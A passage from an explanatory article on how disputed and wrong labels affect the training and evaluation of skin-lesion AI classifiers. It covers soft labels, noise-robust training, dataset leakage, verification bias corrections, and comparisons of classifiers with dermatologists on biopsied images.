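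E = −Σ qₖ log pₖ,

where qₖ is the label's value for diagnosis k and pₖ is the network's probability for it. With the majority label, E keeps shrinking as the melanoma probability approaches 1, so training pushes the network towards certainty about a lesion that divided the experts. With the soft label, E is lowest when the network gives melanoma a probability of 0.625. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* reports that soft labels improved a system that grades prostate tissue, another task on which pathologists often disagree.

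For skin, the German group whose panel of eight pathologists reviewed 792 suspected melanomas has since trained classifiers on expert-panel labels of both kinds. The classifiers sorted lesions into invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma and nevus, some using dermoscopic images and others using scanned pathology slides. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on two test sets.

| Input | Majority labels | Soft labels |
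|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic images | 0.923 and 0.900 | 0.913 and 0.908 |
| Pathology slides | 0.873 and 0.867 | 0.905 and 0.918 |

Soft labels made little difference for the dermoscopic images. They seemed to help with the slides, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. If the improvement is real, a plausible reason for the contrast is that the pathologists disagreed about tissue features that a photograph of the skin surface may not show. With either kind of label, the classifiers had trouble with non-invasive melanomas, as the human experts did.

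### How noise-robust training works

Soft labels require several opinions per image, but most collections have only one. Researchers have therefore developed noise-robust training methods, which try to limit the damage from wrong labels without knowing in advance which ones are wrong.

Many of these methods rely on the fact that a network usually learns common patterns first and memorises exceptions later. In *Robust Learning at Noisy Labeled Medical Images*, Xue, Dou and colleagues (2019) corrupted some of the labels in a set of skin images and trained a network on them. Its training error still fell to zero, which means it had memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones. With 40% of labels corrupted, its accuracy on clean test images was 65.3%, compared with 86.3% after training on the original labels.

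An image with a wrong label tends to produce a large error until the network memorises the label. Xue and colleagues therefore left the images with the largest errors out of each update. This step alone did not help when only 5% of labels were wrong, probably because difficult images with correct labels also produce large errors. The researchers then added a second step, which gave each image a weight between 0 and 1 and reduced the weight of images whose features differed from those of their neighbours. With both steps, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.5% when 5% of labels were wrong and from 65.3% to 75.7% when 40% were wrong.

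Co-teaching, a form of co-training, uses two networks. Each network selects the images in a batch that give it the smallest errors, and the other network trains on them. The networks start from different random weights, so they should make somewhat different mistakes. Developers have to set the share of images to keep, which requires guessing how many labels are wrong.

Other methods model the labelling errors directly. They use a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that a lesion with one true diagnosis receives each possible label. In Hekler's data, the vote labelled 35% of melanomas as nevi and 34% of nevi as melanomas. If a network gives a lesion a probability p of being melanoma, the chance that the vote labelled it melanoma is

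0.65p + 0.34(1 − p).

Training compares this adjusted figure with the label. For p = 0.9 it is about 0.62, so the network can still output 0.9 when only 62% of similar images are labeled melanoma. After training, the developer drops the adjustment and uses p.

The correction assumes that every melanoma has the same 35% chance of being mislabelled. If doctors instead always missed one inconspicuous kind of melanoma and recognised all the others, the average error rate could be the same. But every image of that kind would be labelled a nevus, and the labels would give the network no evidence that these lesions were melanomas.

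### Why random flips are a poor model of doctors' mistakes

Researchers often test these methods by corrupting correct labels, so they know which ones are wrong. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 papers in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*. Of the nine that used dermoscopic images, five tested their methods on artificial errors.

The simplest artificial error replaces a label with another chosen at random, and networks tolerate it surprisingly well. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested this on images of colon tissue in nine classes. With half the labels corrupted at random, an ordinary network's accuracy peaked at 93.8% during training. When the same share of labels was instead corrupted to match another network's likely mistakes, accuracy peaked at 76.6%. Random errors may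 therefore be an easy test of a method for handling wrong labels.

Even the harder test doesn't reproduce the way doctors' mistakes are concentrated on particular lesions. Ma's team used each image's appearance to choose which wrong label it received, but chose the images to mislabel largely at random. Xue's test was closer because it corrupted the labels of images that were hard for a network to classify, although these may not be the images that doctors find hard.

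The same benchmark also compared noise-robust methods on 10,015 skin images, after image-dependent errors were added to a fifth of the training labels. Over the last five rounds of training, an ordinary network averaged 80.0% accuracy and co-teaching 73.1%. About 67% of the images show nevi, so labelling every image "nevus" would have achieved roughly that accuracy. Early in training, co-teaching had discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare diagnoses, and it never identified either afterwards. The network had seen few examples of these diagnoses, so its errors on them were large and they looked mislabelled.

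Methods of this kind beat ordinary training when half the labels were wrong. Ma and colleagues also found that a method called CDR, which restrains the weights most involved in memorising labels, reached 82.0% at the lower noise level without discarding images. When a moderate number of labels are wrong, filtering too aggressively therefore risks losing images of rare diseases, and overall accuracy may not reflect the loss.

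Cino and colleagues found 823 images in the 2019 ISIC collection that all five of their network designs misclassified, when chance alone would have produced between zero and three. They showed 190 of these images to six experienced dermatologists, whose diagnoses agreed with the labels barely more often than by chance (kappa 0.08). Agreement was higher (kappa 0.61) on images that all the networks had classified correctly.

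The researchers could trace the source of the label for 254 of the 823 difficult images, and 245 of those had a tissue diagnosis. Blur explained some of the failures, but many of the rest are probably correctly labelled lesions whose appearance is misleading. A filter that removed images with large errors as mislabelled would throw out the examples on which biopsy labels add the most.

A cleaning tool can also fail in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong labels that the network has learned to reproduce. Li's team tried three automatic detectors on images where the SkinCon labels recorded no redness but a dermatologist's caption mentioned it. All three were worse at ranking these likely omissions than a crude baseline that ignored the image and used only how often redness was marked in that disease. One detector was also three to four times as likely to flag a "redness present" label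 on dark skin as on light skin, and only about half as likely to flag a "redness absent" label, so following its suggestions would have made the bias worse.

### Duplicates, leakage and wrong labels in public collections

*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that 641 lesions appear in both the training and the test images of DermaMNIST, a widely used version of HAM10000 with smaller images. This fault, known as leakage, arose because HAM10000's 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions, and DermaMNIST's creators divided the images without keeping photographs of the same lesion together. The skin results from Ma's benchmark use the same division, so they probably overstate the accuracy of every method.

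Correcting the division between training and test images reduced the test set from 2,005 images to 1,227. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 using the smallest images rose from 73.5% to 83.1%. Abhishek and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this change, because the corrected version has more training images and a different mix of test images. When they trained on all of HAM10000 and tested on separate images from a 2018 competition, accuracy was 67.4%.

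They found worse problems in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs taken from two online atlases, with no biopsy or other confirmation of the diagnoses. Certain images appeared as many as ten times, and 93 pairs of nearly identical images had different diagnoses. Some pictures showed plants or animals. When two dermatologists checked a sample of 504 images, they judged 3.4% mislabelled and only 69% clearly typical of the stated disease. The cleaned collection has 11,394 images.

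The SkinCon photographs come from Fitzpatrick17k, so Li's team could check whether removing duplicates changed the bias in the redness labels. The odds ratio was 0.16 with the duplicates and 0.17 without them. Removing duplicates makes a test fairer, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the labellers made consistently.

Smaller collections built for testing are cleaner. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used software to rank suspicious images in six of them and had three experts check the highest-ranked ones. Near duplicates that all three experts confirmed made up at most 2.8% of any collection. After the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant images from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs from Stanford, the area under the ROC curve fell by one percentage point for one classifier and hardly changed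 for another.

At least two of the three experts also thought that 43 of the DDI labels were wrong, and all three agreed on eight. Gröger and colleagues left the labels unchanged. DDI's diagnoses come from pathology, and an unusual melanoma can look harmless to every dermatologist who sees its photograph. Changing its label to match their opinion would train networks to miss such melanomas.

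## How label errors change measured accuracy

Wrong labels in the training images make a classifier worse, while wrong labels in the test images change only its measured accuracy. The measured accuracy is too low if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, and can be much too high if the errors are the same.

### When the mistakes are unrelated

Suppose that 10,000 of 20,000 lesions are cancers, and that an AI is truly 90% sensitive and 90% specific. The reference standard is a vote by dermatologists with a sensitivity of 64.9% and a specificity of 66.2%, the same as in Hekler and colleagues' training experiment. Assume for now that the AI's errors and the vote's errors are conditionally independent, meaning that within each group, cancers and harmless lesions, the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the vote was right or wrong.

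| True status | Label from the vote | Lesions | AI flags | AI clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cancer | 6,490 | 5,841 | 649 |
| Cancer | Not cancer | 3,510 | 3,159 | 351 |
| Not cancer | Cancer | 3,380 | 338 | 3,042 |
| Not cancer | Not cancer | 6,620 | 662 | 5,958 |

The dermatologists' vote labels 9,870 lesions as cancer, and the AI flags 6,179 of them, for an apparent sensitivity of 62.6%. The AI clears 6,309 of the 10,130 lesions labelled "not cancer", for an apparent specificity of 62.3%. Most of the AI's apparent mistakes are lesions that the vote mislabelled, including 3,159 of its 3,821 apparent false alarms, which are cancers that the AI caught and the dermatologists missed.

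For the general case, let P be the prevalence of cancer, Se and Sp the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference standard. Then

apparent sensitivity = [P·Se·Seᵣ + (1 − P)(1 − Sp)(1 − Spᵣ)] / [P·Seᵣ + (1 − P)(1 − Spᵣ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − P)·Sp·Spᵣ + P(1 − Se)(1 − Seᵣ)] / [(1 − P)·Spᵣ + P(1 − Seᵣ)].

Measured sensitivity is the share of lesions labelled cancer that the AI flags as cancer. Some of those lesions may be harmless ones labelled cancer by mistake, so measured sensitivity is an average of the AI's flagging rate for real cancers (Se) and its flagging rate for harmless lesions (1 − Sp), weighted by the shares of cancer labels that are right and wrong. Any useful AI flags cancers more often than harmless lesions, so label errors unrelated to the AI's own errors can lower its measured sensitivity but never raise it. The same reasoning applies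 to specificity.

Measured against this vote, a perfect AI would have an apparent sensitivity of only 65.8%, while a coin toss would get 50%. Measured differences between classifiers also shrink. An AI with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% would score 59.5%, only three points below the one with 90%. A larger test set would make these figures more precise but would not bring them closer to the true values.

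Label errors make measured sensitivity depend on how common cancer is. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity, scored against references of varying quality. With a reference that is right 90% of the time, apparent sensitivity works out to 74% when half the cases are positive and 50% when a tenth are. Apparent specificity at the lower prevalence is 79%, close to the true 80%.

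When cancer is rare, label errors mainly reduce measured sensitivity, because a small fraction of the harmless lesions can outnumber the cancers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lesions are cancers, all correctly labelled, and 1% of the other 9,900 are wrongly labelled as cancer. Then 99 of the 199 cancer labels are wrong. An AI with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags about 100 of those 199 lesions (90 cancers and about 10 harmless ones), so its measured sensitivity is about 50%.

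### When the mistakes are shared

A second AI that copies the dermatologists' vote exactly would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100% when scored against that vote. It would also miss 3,510 of the 10,000 cancers (35%) and flag 3,380 harmless lesions. The first AI finds 2,510 more cancers but scores almost 40 points lower against the vote. Label errors can therefore make a classifier look worse than it is, or better than it is if it makes the same errors.

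Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Statisticians account for partly shared errors by adding a covariance term, c. The share of cancers that both the AI and the reference detect is then Se·Seᵣ + c, where c is zero if their errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to miss the same cases.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example that resembles many skin-lesion collections, in which pathologists confirmed every cancer label but some lesions labeled benign may be missed cancers. In the example, a fifth of the patients have the disease. The reference test detects half of them and produces no false positives, while the new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test's apparent sensitivity is still 80%, but its apparent specificity drops to 82.2% because cases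 that it finds and the reference misses count as false positives. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients, their covariance is 0.08. The share of diseased patients detected by both tests is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.08, or 48%. The reference detects 50%, so the new test's apparent sensitivity is 48/50, or 96%.

Foody gives a more extreme example, a simulated classifier no better than a coin toss. It achieved a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient when scored against a reference that was wrong 30% of the time and shared errors with the classifier. Some researchers recommend this measure because a high value supposedly requires good performance on both classes.

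In dermatology, networks and doctors are likely to make some of the same errors. Hekler's network, which was trained on doctors' votes, scored 11 points higher when tested against doctors' votes than against biopsy results. A network can make the same mistakes as doctors even if it didn't learn them from doctors' labels, because a blurred or misleading picture can lead both to the wrong diagnosis. When Cino and colleagues showed dermatologists the images that all their networks had misclassified, the dermatologists' assessments matched the label 29.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% on images that every network had classified correctly. Their majority diagnosis identified 53% of the melanomas in the first group and 90% in the second. A test labelled by dermatologists from the same pictures would therefore probably overstate the accuracy of even a network trained entirely on biopsy labels.

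*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes a reference's independence from its accuracy. A label read from the image under test is not independent of that image, even if the reader is highly skilled. Such a label can support a claim that the AI agrees with experts about what the image shows, but not a claim that it detects disease. For skin photographs, biopsy is the more accurate reference and also the more independent one, since the pathologist examines tissue rather than the photograph. Dataset builders lose some of that independence when they use the photograph to decide which slides to re-examine, as the HAM10000 team did.

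### Working back to the true accuracy

If researchers know how often the labels are wrong, they can try to undo the distortion. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two ways of doing so. The more accurate one, known as the Staquet method, estimates

true sensitivity = (F × Spᵣ − B) / (L − N(1 − Spᵣ)).

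N is the number of lesions, F the number the AI flagged, L the number labelled cancer, and B the number flagged but labelled "not cancer". In the example with 20,000 lesions, F is 10,000, L is 9,870 and B is 3,821. The estimate is 2,799 / 3,110, or 90%, which matches the true value.

The method requires the AI's errors to be unrelated to the errors in the labels. For the AI that copies the vote, the same formula gives a sensitivity of 210%. Researchers can see that this is impossible, but if the AI shares fewer of the vote's errors, the result may be plausible but false. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, neither method worked when the errors were clearly correlated.

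The Staquet method can fail when a disease is rare, even if the errors are unrelated. Below a prevalence of about 10%, it sometimes gave impossible results. At 1%, its average estimate of sensitivity was about five trillion, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1. Melanoma is often that rare among the lesions a screening service sees.

The corrected figure can also depend heavily on the correction method. In one clinical dataset, researchers had compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsy, which they assumed to be 74% sensitive and 91% specific. The cell test's uncorrected sensitivity was 65%. The Staquet method raised it to 89%, and the Brenner method lowered it to 50%.

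The labels' error rates are often unknown. Latent class models treat the true diagnosis as unknown too and estimate it together with the accuracy of each test. But an AI result and a label for each lesion produce only four counts, which give three independent proportions. Three proportions cannot determine five unknowns (the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of both the AI and the label), so the model needs further assumptions. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a model for bowel cancer that assumes the reference never produces a false positive and that its errors are unrelated to those of the test under study. Neither assumption is safe for melanoma, since pathologists diagnose some benign moles as melanoma and many of the same lesions are hard for both doctors and classifiers.

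### Verification bias

The reference standard can also be missing. Suppose 60 of 1,000 lesions are cancers. An AI flags 300 lesions, including 57 cancers, and clears the other 700, including three cancers. Its true sensitivity is 57/60, or 95%, and its true specificity is 697/940, or 74%.

If doctors biopsy every flagged lesion and none of the cleared ones, they will find 57 cancers. The AI's measured sensitivity on the biopsied lesions will be 100%, because it flagged all of those cancers. Its measured specificity will be zero, because it also flagged every harmless lesion that was biopsied. This distortion, called verification bias, overstates sensitivity and understates specificity whenever doctors are more likely to biopsy flagged lesions than cleared ones.

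The usual remedy is the Begg–Greenes correction. Doctors biopsy some of the cleared lesions, and researchers assume that the rest contain cancer at the same rate. If the AI flagged n₁ lesions and cleared n₂, and cancer turned up in a share p₁ of the biopsied flagged lesions and p₂ of the biopsied cleared ones, then

corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂).

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with an invented imaging study of 500 patients. Doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and found 50 cancers. They also biopsied 40 of the 400 with normal scans and found five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After correction for the patients who were not biopsied, sensitivity fell to 57% and specificity rose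 to 91%. The corrected figures show that the scan was better at identifying healthy patients than at finding cancer, the reverse of the uncorrected result.

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on how many missed cancers the biopsies happen to find, because the correction multiplies that small number. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. In the skin example, if doctors biopsied 70 of the 700 cleared lesions at random, no possible result would give the true sensitivity of 95%. There is a 73% chance that they would find none of the three cancers, which would give 100%. If they found one, the correction would scale that up to ten among all 700 and give 85%.

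Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants, a tenth of whom had the reference test. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people who all had the reference test. The estimates are even less precise when the screening test is good, because there are few missed cancers to count.

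The Begg–Greenes correction also assumes that, among lesions with the same AI result, the decision to biopsy does not depend on whether the lesion is cancer. This holds when lesions are biopsied at random, but not in ordinary care, where doctors biopsy the cleared lesions that worry them. If they biopsy the 20 most suspicious of the 700 cleared lesions and find two of the three cancers, the formula applies that 10% rate to all 700. It then counts 70 cancers instead of three, and the corrected sensitivity drops to 45%.

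Researchers can relax the assumption by accounting for other information that influenced the decision to biopsy. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version for breast cancer that uses imaging and clinical information, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests at once. A skin study could group lesions by both the AI's result and the dermatologist's level of suspicion, then apply the correction within each group. But this requires some biopsies in every group. In the example, doctors biopsied all 20 suspicious lesions and none of the other 680, so the data contain no information about the group with the remaining cancer. To estimate sensitivity reliably, researchers would have to biopsy some lesions that both the AI and the doctor classify as harmless, which is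 hard to justify to the patients.

### When flagged and cleared lesions get different checks

Many studies avoid missing labels through differential verification, in which flagged lesions get a biopsy and cleared ones get a dermatologist's opinion. Every lesion then has a reference standard, but part of the bias remains.

In the example with 60 cancers, a dermatologist who examines the 700 cleared lesions might recognise one of the three cancers and mistake the other two for moles. Because the dermatologist and the AI both missed those two, the study counts only 58 cancers, of which the AI flagged 57, and reports a sensitivity of 98.3%. If all three look harmless to the dermatologist, the study reports 100%.

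An AI can be scored as correct on a borderline lesion whether it flags the lesion or clears it. For example, some pathologists might call an atypical mole melanoma in situ, while most dermatologists would leave it alone. If the AI flags the mole, the pathologist may diagnose melanoma, and the study records a correct detection. If the AI clears it, the dermatologist calls it benign, and the study records that answer as correct too.

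In public collections, nearly every lesion labeled as cancer is one that a doctor suspected. If a classifier flags a melanoma that doctors overlooked, that counts as a false alarm. Tests on these collections therefore measure how well a classifier finds the cancers that doctors already find, and cannot show whether it would find others.

A clinic can narrow the gap by having dermatologists judge the cleared lesions without knowing the AI's result, or by following up the patients it discharged. Blinding keeps the AI's result from influencing the dermatologists, but they and the AI can still mistake the same melanoma for a mole.

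### Why negative predictive value looks so good

Missed cancers that nobody discovers also raise the negative predictive value (NPV). But even with perfect labels, NPV rises as cancer gets rarer, and its formula shows why:

NPV = Sp(1 − P) / [Sp(1 − P) + (1 − Se)P].

When cancer prevalence (P) is low, a classifier misses few cancers, (1 − Se)P, relative to the benign lesions, even if its sensitivity (Se) is low. The table compares two classifiers with a program that calls every lesion benign.

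| Classifier | NPV at 1% prevalence | NPV at 6% | NPV at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything benign | 99.0% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 70% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 70% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |

If 1% of lesions are melanomas, the three programs' negative predictive values (NPVs) differ by less than one percentage point. Yet among 10,000 lesions with 100 melanomas, the first program misses all 100, the second misses 50 and the third misses five. A coin toss would also have an NPV of 99%.

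Comparing a patient's risk before and after the all-clear is more informative. At 1% prevalence, the classifier with 95% sensitivity lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,390, a fourteenfold reduction. The one with 50% sensitivity lowers it only to about 1 in 140. For rare cancers, the ratio of the risk after to the risk before is close to the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se)/Sp, which does not depend on prevalence as long as the labels are right. A maker that advertises an NPV above 99% should also report how many cancers were in the test and how many of them the system cleared.

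### Scoring against uncertain labels

The calculations so far treat each label as either right or wrong. When several experts have judged a lesion, researchers can instead keep their differing judgments and use them to calculate the score.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines how uncertain labels affect the measured accuracy of classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions from ordinary photographs. Several dermatologists each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses for every case. The standard procedure gives a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third for each third, then treats the diagnosis with the highest total as correct. If one doctor lists melanoma and then nevus, and another lists only nevus, nevus wins by 1.5 points to 1, and an AI that answers "melanoma" is marked wrong.

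Stutz and colleagues treat the resulting shares, 60% nevus and 40% melanoma, as an uncertain estimate. They draw many plausible alternatives from a probability distribution centred on those shares, score the classifier against the leading diagnosis in each draw, and average the scores. A reliability setting controls how widely the draws spread. With a setting of 10, nevus leads in about 75% of draws, so the answer "nevus" scores about 0.75 and "melanoma" about 0.25. With a setting of 100, which expresses much more trust in the doctors, nevus leads in about 98% of draws.

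In one real case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between a hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and melanoma. One classifier's three suggestions left out melanoma, and they contained the leading diagnosis in 70% of draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. Another classifier's three suggestions included both conditions, and they contained the leading diagnosis in at least 99% of draws under both models.

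For at least a quarter of cases, the leading diagnosis was seriously uncertain. The classifiers' accuracy over the whole test varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and the standard procedure usually overstated accuracy. Uncertainty often remained even when the researchers grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, so accuracy on high-risk cases depends on which cases one counts as high-risk. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to careless labelling.

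The method cannot determine how far to trust the doctors, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of reliability settings. They warn that the wrong statistical model may not lead to the truth even with unlimited annotators, and they had no biopsy results to check the scores against.

Ignoring disagreement among experts can undermine a system's safety margin as well as its accuracy score. Some classifiers return a list of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) reports that lists of skin conditions calibrated on majority labels to a 72% target fell short by 10% on average when measured against the experts' individual opinions.

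Lionetti and colleagues propose a simpler calculation for yes-or-no questions. The ordinary area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. In their soft version, each lesion counts partly as a cancer and partly as harmless. If the experts' probability of cancer is pⱼ for one lesion and pᵢ for another, ranking the first above the second adds pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) to a sum, which is then scaled by the total amounts of cancer and non-cancer.

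Suppose all the experts call lesion A cancer, 60% call B cancer, and none call C cancer. A majority vote labels both A and B as cancer, so the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C both get a perfect ordinary score. With soft labels, the ranking that puts the undisputed cancer first scores higher. A, B, C earns 0.4 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.0 in credit, while B, A, C earns 0 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

Lionetti and colleagues used soft measures to compare four networks on chest X-rays and on three features of skin lesions: asymmetry, border and colour. Scores generally fell, and the ranking of the networks often changed. VGG-16, an older design, scored best for border and colour. Rankings with these measures were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations. For skin, though, the raters were groups of students and the labels described visible features, so the experiment does not show which network would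 find more cancers. Soft measures work with any set of probabilities, but the quality of the results depends on the method used to produce those probabilities.

Disagreement among experts also limits the score even a good doctor can achieve. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this as a biased coin toss. If three of five experts chose the majority label, another expert should match it about 60% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers. On 100 such cases, that expert's chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. A test of disputed cases therefore cannot distinguish experts from guessers, so matching a doctor's accuracy on it means little.

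One test of the model used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, with three other radiologists for comparison. The three matched the label about 95% of the time when the five had agreed, and 63% of the time when the vote was three to two, close to the predicted 60%. In detecting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists beat the AI models by more than 20 points on the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) when the labels were unanimous. The models did slightly better on the most disputed images, so a single score for all the images would hide most of the radiologists' lead on the unanimous ones.

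Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. In the German study of suspected melanomas, this would mean one score for the 424 lesions on which all eight pathologists agreed and others for the remaining 368. Dropping the disputed lesions would be a mistake because they include most of the thin melanomas. The coin-toss model assumes that the majority label is correct and that a new expert behaves like the earlier ones. Biopsy can contradict the majority of dermatologists, so the model suits a panel of pathologists better than a group of dermatologists voting on photographs.

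When images lack labels from several doctors, researchers sometimes simulate them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) gave each image in the 2019 ISIC collection labels from nine simulated dermatologists. It reports that adjusting a classifier's probabilities to match the spread of these labels improved its calibration. However, the simulated dermatologists were as likely to disagree about a textbook melanoma as about one that looks like a mole, because their errors depended only on the diagnosis.

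Dermatologists can unanimously mistake a melanoma for a mole. Soft labels would then give cancer a probability of zero, and sorting by agreement would put the lesion in the most trusted group. An AI that called it benign would get full credit under each of these methods unless someone had taken a biopsy.

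## Tests on stored images with biopsy results

Researchers can cheaply test a classifier against biopsy results by using stored photographs of lesions that doctors later biopsied. Many of the best-known comparisons between classifiers and doctors use such images. Classifiers do well in these tests when the images resemble their training data in source and disease, but they do much worse on harder lesions and on diseases missing from that data.

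### The first claims of dermatologist-level accuracy

The best-known early study is Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. They trained an Inception v3 network on about 127,000 images, many labeled by dermatologists rather than pathologists, but compared it with doctors on biopsied lesions. One test had images of 65 carcinomas and 70 seborrheic keratoses, another had 33 melanomas and 97 nevi, and a third had dermoscopic images of 71 melanomas and 40 nevi. At least 21 dermatologists took each test, deciding for each image whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The area under the network's ROC curve was above 0.91 in all three tests, and most of the dermatologists' results fell below the curve.

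Each test was a choice between two groups of lesions, and the researchers had removed blurry and distant pictures. When the network chose among nine groups of diseases, its accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 53.3% and 55.0% for two dermatologists. Esteva and colleagues called that comparison inconclusive because biopsy had not confirmed all the labels. They also said the network still needed testing in a clinic, on the full range of lesions doctors see.

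### Harder lesions and unfamiliar diseases

By 2018, according to ISIC, the leading algorithms were consistently outperforming clinicians in tests on images. ISIC designed its 2019 challenge to be harder. Competitors trained their systems on 25,331 dermoscopic images from HAM10000 and the Barcelona collection, sorted into eight diagnostic categories. The 8,238 test images also included diseases outside those categories, which the systems were supposed to flag as such. The labels for all the cancers and for the biopsied benign lesions came from pathology.

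Combalia and colleagues scored 129 entries from 64 teams by balanced accuracy. This measure takes the share of cases a system gets right for each diagnosis and averages those shares, so rare diseases count as much as common moles. The best entry scored 82.0% on the HAM10000 images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. The median score fell from 68% on HAM10000 to 49% on familiar diseases from Barcelona, and to 42% when unfamiliar diseases were included.

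Barcelona had also supplied training images, so the drop does not measure performance at a new hospital. It probably reflects harder lesions and more variable pictures. An earlier ISIC contest between 511 doctors and 139 algorithms provides better evidence about new sources. The ASCO Post's *Performance of Machine-Learning Classifiers in the Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* reports that the top three algorithms' lead over human experts was significantly smaller on images from sources not in the training set.

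Most of the unfamiliar images in 2019 showed benign conditions, mainly inflammatory diseases and scars. The 25 best entries classified 47.1% of them as cancer on average. Their most common classification was basal cell carcinoma, probably because it is often pink, like scars and inflamed skin. The winning team had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train its system to recognise images outside the eight categories, but the system recognised only 1.6% of the unfamiliar images.

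Eighteen dermatologists also classified a sample of the test images. They recognised only 26% of the unfamiliar ones, but the average for all the algorithms was 6%. On familiar diseases, the top three algorithms usually did better than the doctors. They identified 91% of basal cell carcinomas, while the doctors identified 70%. For nevi the figures were 76% and 56%, and for melanoma they were 70% and 62%, though the melanoma difference could be due to chance.

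The best entries were also less accurate on unusual examples of familiar diseases. They correctly classified 83% of pigmented nevi but only 35% of nevi without pigment, and 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of melanomas without pigment. Results also depended on the camera. On images from the Vienna mole-monitoring system, which had contributed almost nothing but nevi to HAM10000, the top 25 entries correctly classified 99% of nevi and missed every melanoma. There may have been very few melanomas from that source, but we would expect this result if the networks had learned to associate its images with nevi.

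### A foundation model against 652 doctors

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues, June 2026) compared three AI models with 652 doctors, using 1,117 cases from an online dermoscopy test. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that each case included at least one ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image and the patient's history, and that image quality varied as it does in routine practice. Each doctor assessed 100 cases drawn at random within set groups. The study's abstract does not report how many of the reference diagnoses came from biopsy.

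The table gives accuracy across nine diagnostic categories. PanDerm is the dermatology foundation model that Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024.

| Readers or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors with less than 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| Doctors with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
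| PanDerm, with photographs and patient data added | 66.3% |

The image-only version of PanDerm beat doctors with less than three years of experience, matched those with three to ten years, and scored two points below the most experienced group. The researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours, so the cases were probably harder than those in an ordinary clinic.

On the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the doctors. It correctly cleared 94% of benign lesions, while the doctors cleared 65%. Balanced accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so these figures imply that PanDerm caught only about 70% of malignant lesions and the doctors as a group about 65%. The most experienced doctors, however, had the highest sensitivity of all. PanDerm's area under the ROC curve was 0.91,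 so a lower threshold would probably have caught more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms.

Adding photographs and patient data made PanDerm less accurate. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because the model had trained on close-up photographs, while many in the test were taken from farther away. Many of the cancers that both versions missed seemed to be on the hands or feet, and public training collections contain few melanomas from those areas.

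### Frontier chatbots against a ten-year-old network

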